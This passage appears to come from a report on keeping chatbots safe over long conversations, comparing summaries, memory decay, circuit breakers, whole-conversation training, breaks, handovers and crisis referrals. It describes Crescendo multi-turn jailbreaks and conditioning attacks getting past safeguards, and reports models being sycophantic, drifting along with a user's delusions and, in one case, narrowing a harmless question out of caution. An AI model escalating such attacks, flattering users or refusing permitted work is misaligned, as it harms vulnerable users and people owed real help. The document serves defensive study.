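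Starting a new session removes all of the earlier text, but the user then has to explain everything again. Someone planning dinners only has to mention a nut allergy again, but someone who has spent weeks describing a bereavement may feel that they have lost a confidant.

Branching from an earlier message is a compromise that keeps the useful beginning of a conversation and discards what followed. Anthropic, for instance, lets users do this after Claude ends a conversation. But the user has to know where things went wrong. Brooks, for example, would have had no reason to go back to the reply that called his remark about mathematics incredibly insightful.

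Summaries keep more of what the user needs. On some paid plans, Anthropic's Claude automatically summarises the earlier part of a long chat. But the model that writes the summary has read the same one-sided text as the model that wrote the answers, and may have been influenced in the same way.

Suppose a user has spent 200 messages on a theory and has mentioned three sleepless nights and a worried brother. A summary meant to help the work continue might say that the user discovered a new framework and now plans to contact the authorities. The word "discovered" presents the user's claim as fact. The summary omits the sleepless nights and the brother's worry because they have nothing to do with the theory. From then on, the model has only the summary, so it cannot detect either mistake.

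*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes the general mechanism. A model's replies contain its own inferences, which stay in the context, and later inferences rely on them more and more. The paper proposes this as a theory and does not measure it, but the theory is consistent with Mao and colleagues' finding that agents' saved notes often gave a claim more authority than the user had given it.

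A summary could also weaken conditioning by reducing a hundred bleak stories to one neutral sentence. Researchers could test which effect is larger by asking a model the same question after a full transcript, after its summary and in a fresh chat. No one appears to have published that comparison.

Separated memory, another of Yu and colleagues' proposals, protects users from each other's stories but not from their own.

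A product can also keep whole subjects out of memory. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, since August 2026 users have been able to edit or delete anything in Claude's memory, and topics such as health and beliefs are left out unless the user chooses to include them. This protects privacy and would keep many of the bleak things users confide out of later chats, but it could also keep out a record of a user's recent manic episode. OpenAI's safety summaries, by contrast, preserve such warnings.

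Yu and colleagues also suggest letting the influence of emotional text decay. If each message lost 10% of its remaining weight whenever a new one arrived, a story from 20 messages ago would keep about 12% of its original weight. However many such stories a user sent, their combined weight would never exceed that of ten new ones, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The influence of a single bad evening would soon fade, but it would stay near the maximum if someone confided in the chatbot every evening.

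### Training on whole conversations

Safety training on single messages may not carry over to conversations. The clearest example is circuit breakers, a method Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. They trained a model so that its activations while processing harmful text pointed in a direction unrelated to the original model's. This disrupts the model when it starts to write something harmful, however the request was worded. They reported that the trained model gave in to only 3.8% of single-message attacks, on average, when the attacks were of kinds the training had not covered.

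Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on the same protected model, making 20 attempts at each of ten forbidden goals, and 54.2% of the attempts succeeded. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 3.8%, because each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and withdraw up to ten failed messages, or up to 20 messages in all. Twenty independent tries at a 3.8% success rate would also produce at least one success about 54% of the time. A better comparison is with the unprotected model, on which Crescendo succeeded only slightly more often, so circuit breakers gave little protection against this attack.

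A classifier trained on activations from single exchanges recognised harmful text in other single exchanges almost perfectly, but it marked most of a harmful answer at the end of a Crescendo conversation as harmless. The activation direction that Husieva and Alvarez learned from whole conversations did not have this weakness, so training on whole conversations might partly correct it.

Much of the published evidence on long conversations comes from model developers. In a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported how often several Claude models responded appropriately to single messages and in longer conversations. Some tests measured recovery from a bad turn. For these, Anthropic took real conversations with older models and had a newer model write the next reply, as though it had written the earlier ones too.

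| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Longer conversations about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 78% | 86% | not reported |
| Recovery in real conversations about mental health or self-harm | 36% | 73% | 91% | not reported |
| Recovery in real conversations that may have been sycophantic | not reported | 16.5% | 10% | 37% |

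These models perform almost alike on single messages but differ widely in longer tests. Opus 4.5 usually corrected course in conversations about self-harm but rarely did so in sycophantic ones. Anthropic had not selected the sycophantic conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. The company still accepts that all three models have a lot of room to improve.

Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive, and then reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives an example of the drawbacks of firmness. Haiku 4.5 told a user who was neglecting sleep and food that relying on a chatbot was a warning sign, and it held its position when the user took its directness as proof that it was conscious. But it treated the user's distress only as evidence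 that they needed professional help, and across the tests it was more dismissive than GPT-5.5.

Later training targeted the ways users wear down a model's resistance. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted personal advice. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Anthropic's researchers used the patterns behind these failures to build artificial training scenarios about relationships. In one pattern, the user supplies a lot of one-sided detail, which is close to unintended conditioning.

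The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other subjects. The test again used real conversations that had already gone wrong. Anthropic does not attribute all of the improvement to the new training data, because much else changed between the two models.

Training can also make a model keep to an assigned role. Leins and colleagues cite work by Abdulhai and colleagues, who rewarded models for consistency over whole conversations and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. But consistency is only desirable if the role is, because a model that had already become bleak could be consistent by staying bleak.

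### Breaks, handovers and referrals

A break may help the user a lot by giving them time to sleep, eat or talk to a friend, but it changes nothing for the model, which reads the same history when the user returns to the same chat. The three-hour reminders in California's law and OpenAI's prompts to pause could help users in this way, but neither company data nor outside studies seem to show how often people follow them. Such advice can also go wrong. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported that Claude was giving this advice unprompted, and that even Anthropic did not seem to fully understand why.

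Handing the conversation to a more careful model works only if that model can resist the influence of the earlier exchanges. Anthropic's recovery tests come close to measuring this, and Opus 4.5's scores of 91% and 10% suggest that the result depends heavily on the subject. When the New York Times gave excerpts from Brooks's conversation to two other chatbots, both continued in much the same way. It might work better to ask the second model to assess the transcript as someone else's conversation, much as Brooks eventually did with Gemini.

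Handing a question over to another model can also interrupt legitimate work. A writer for Android Authority reported that Fable 5 passed a hypothetical question about alien biology to Opus 4.8, which answered a much narrower version as a precaution.

Referring a user to outside help brings in someone who has not read the conversation and can act outside it. When a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, Anthropic shows a banner with helplines and other support, drawn from a network that covers more than 170 countries. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. It found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and continued to do so when they objected or changed the subject. The classifier can also be triggered by fiction about suicide, so some novelists will see the banner. Brooks probably would not have triggered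 it, because he was excited about his discoveries and gave no sign of wanting to hurt himself.

Outsiders can check these measures only in part. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) tracks changes to Anthropic's published prompts. According to an automated summary on Willison's site, the rules dropped in Fable 5.1 include one against inviting users to keep talking. When Willison questioned the model, its answers described further instructions about memory and ending chats that are missing from the published prompt. Anthropic may have moved some of the dropped rules into these unpublished instructions or into training, but users cannot tell.

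### Which measure suits which threat

The table matches the measures to gradual escalation and both forms of conditioning. "Untested" means no published test appears to exist, and "poor fit" means the measure does not address how the threat works.

| Measure | Gradual escalation | Deliberate conditioning | Unintended conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated general reminders | Untested | Untested | Untested |
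| Telling the model about the user's state | Poor fit | Poor fit | Tested with simulated users, promising |
| Clearing the history | Tested, partial benefit | Untested | Untested |
| Separate memory for each user | Poor fit | Tested on leaked entries, not on stories | Poor fit |
| Summaries and expiring memory | Untested | Untested | Tested only for safety notes on self-harm and violence |
| Circuit breakers | Tested, little benefit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
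| Training on long conversations | Gains reported for GPT-6 Astra, cause unclear | Untested | Tested on self-harm and sycophancy, mixed results |
| Breaks | Poor fit | Poor fit | Untested |
| Handover to another model | Untested | Untested | Tested indirectly, mixed results |
| Referral to people | Poor fit | Untested | Tested for crises only |

The column for deliberate conditioning is nearly empty, but starting a fresh session for each visitor and storing nothing would stop the kiosk attack without further research. Escalation is harder to stop this way, because the attack that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested usually succeeded even without the conversation history. Clearing the history would therefore have to be combined with better refusals.

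The tests for unintended conditioning cover self-harm, delusion and flattery, where a bad answer is fairly easy to recognise. None of them covers a chatbot that has become discouraging. Researchers could repeat the experiment with grim and neutral stories using a reminder, a summary or a newly trained model, and count how many more users the chatbot then tells to join the choir.
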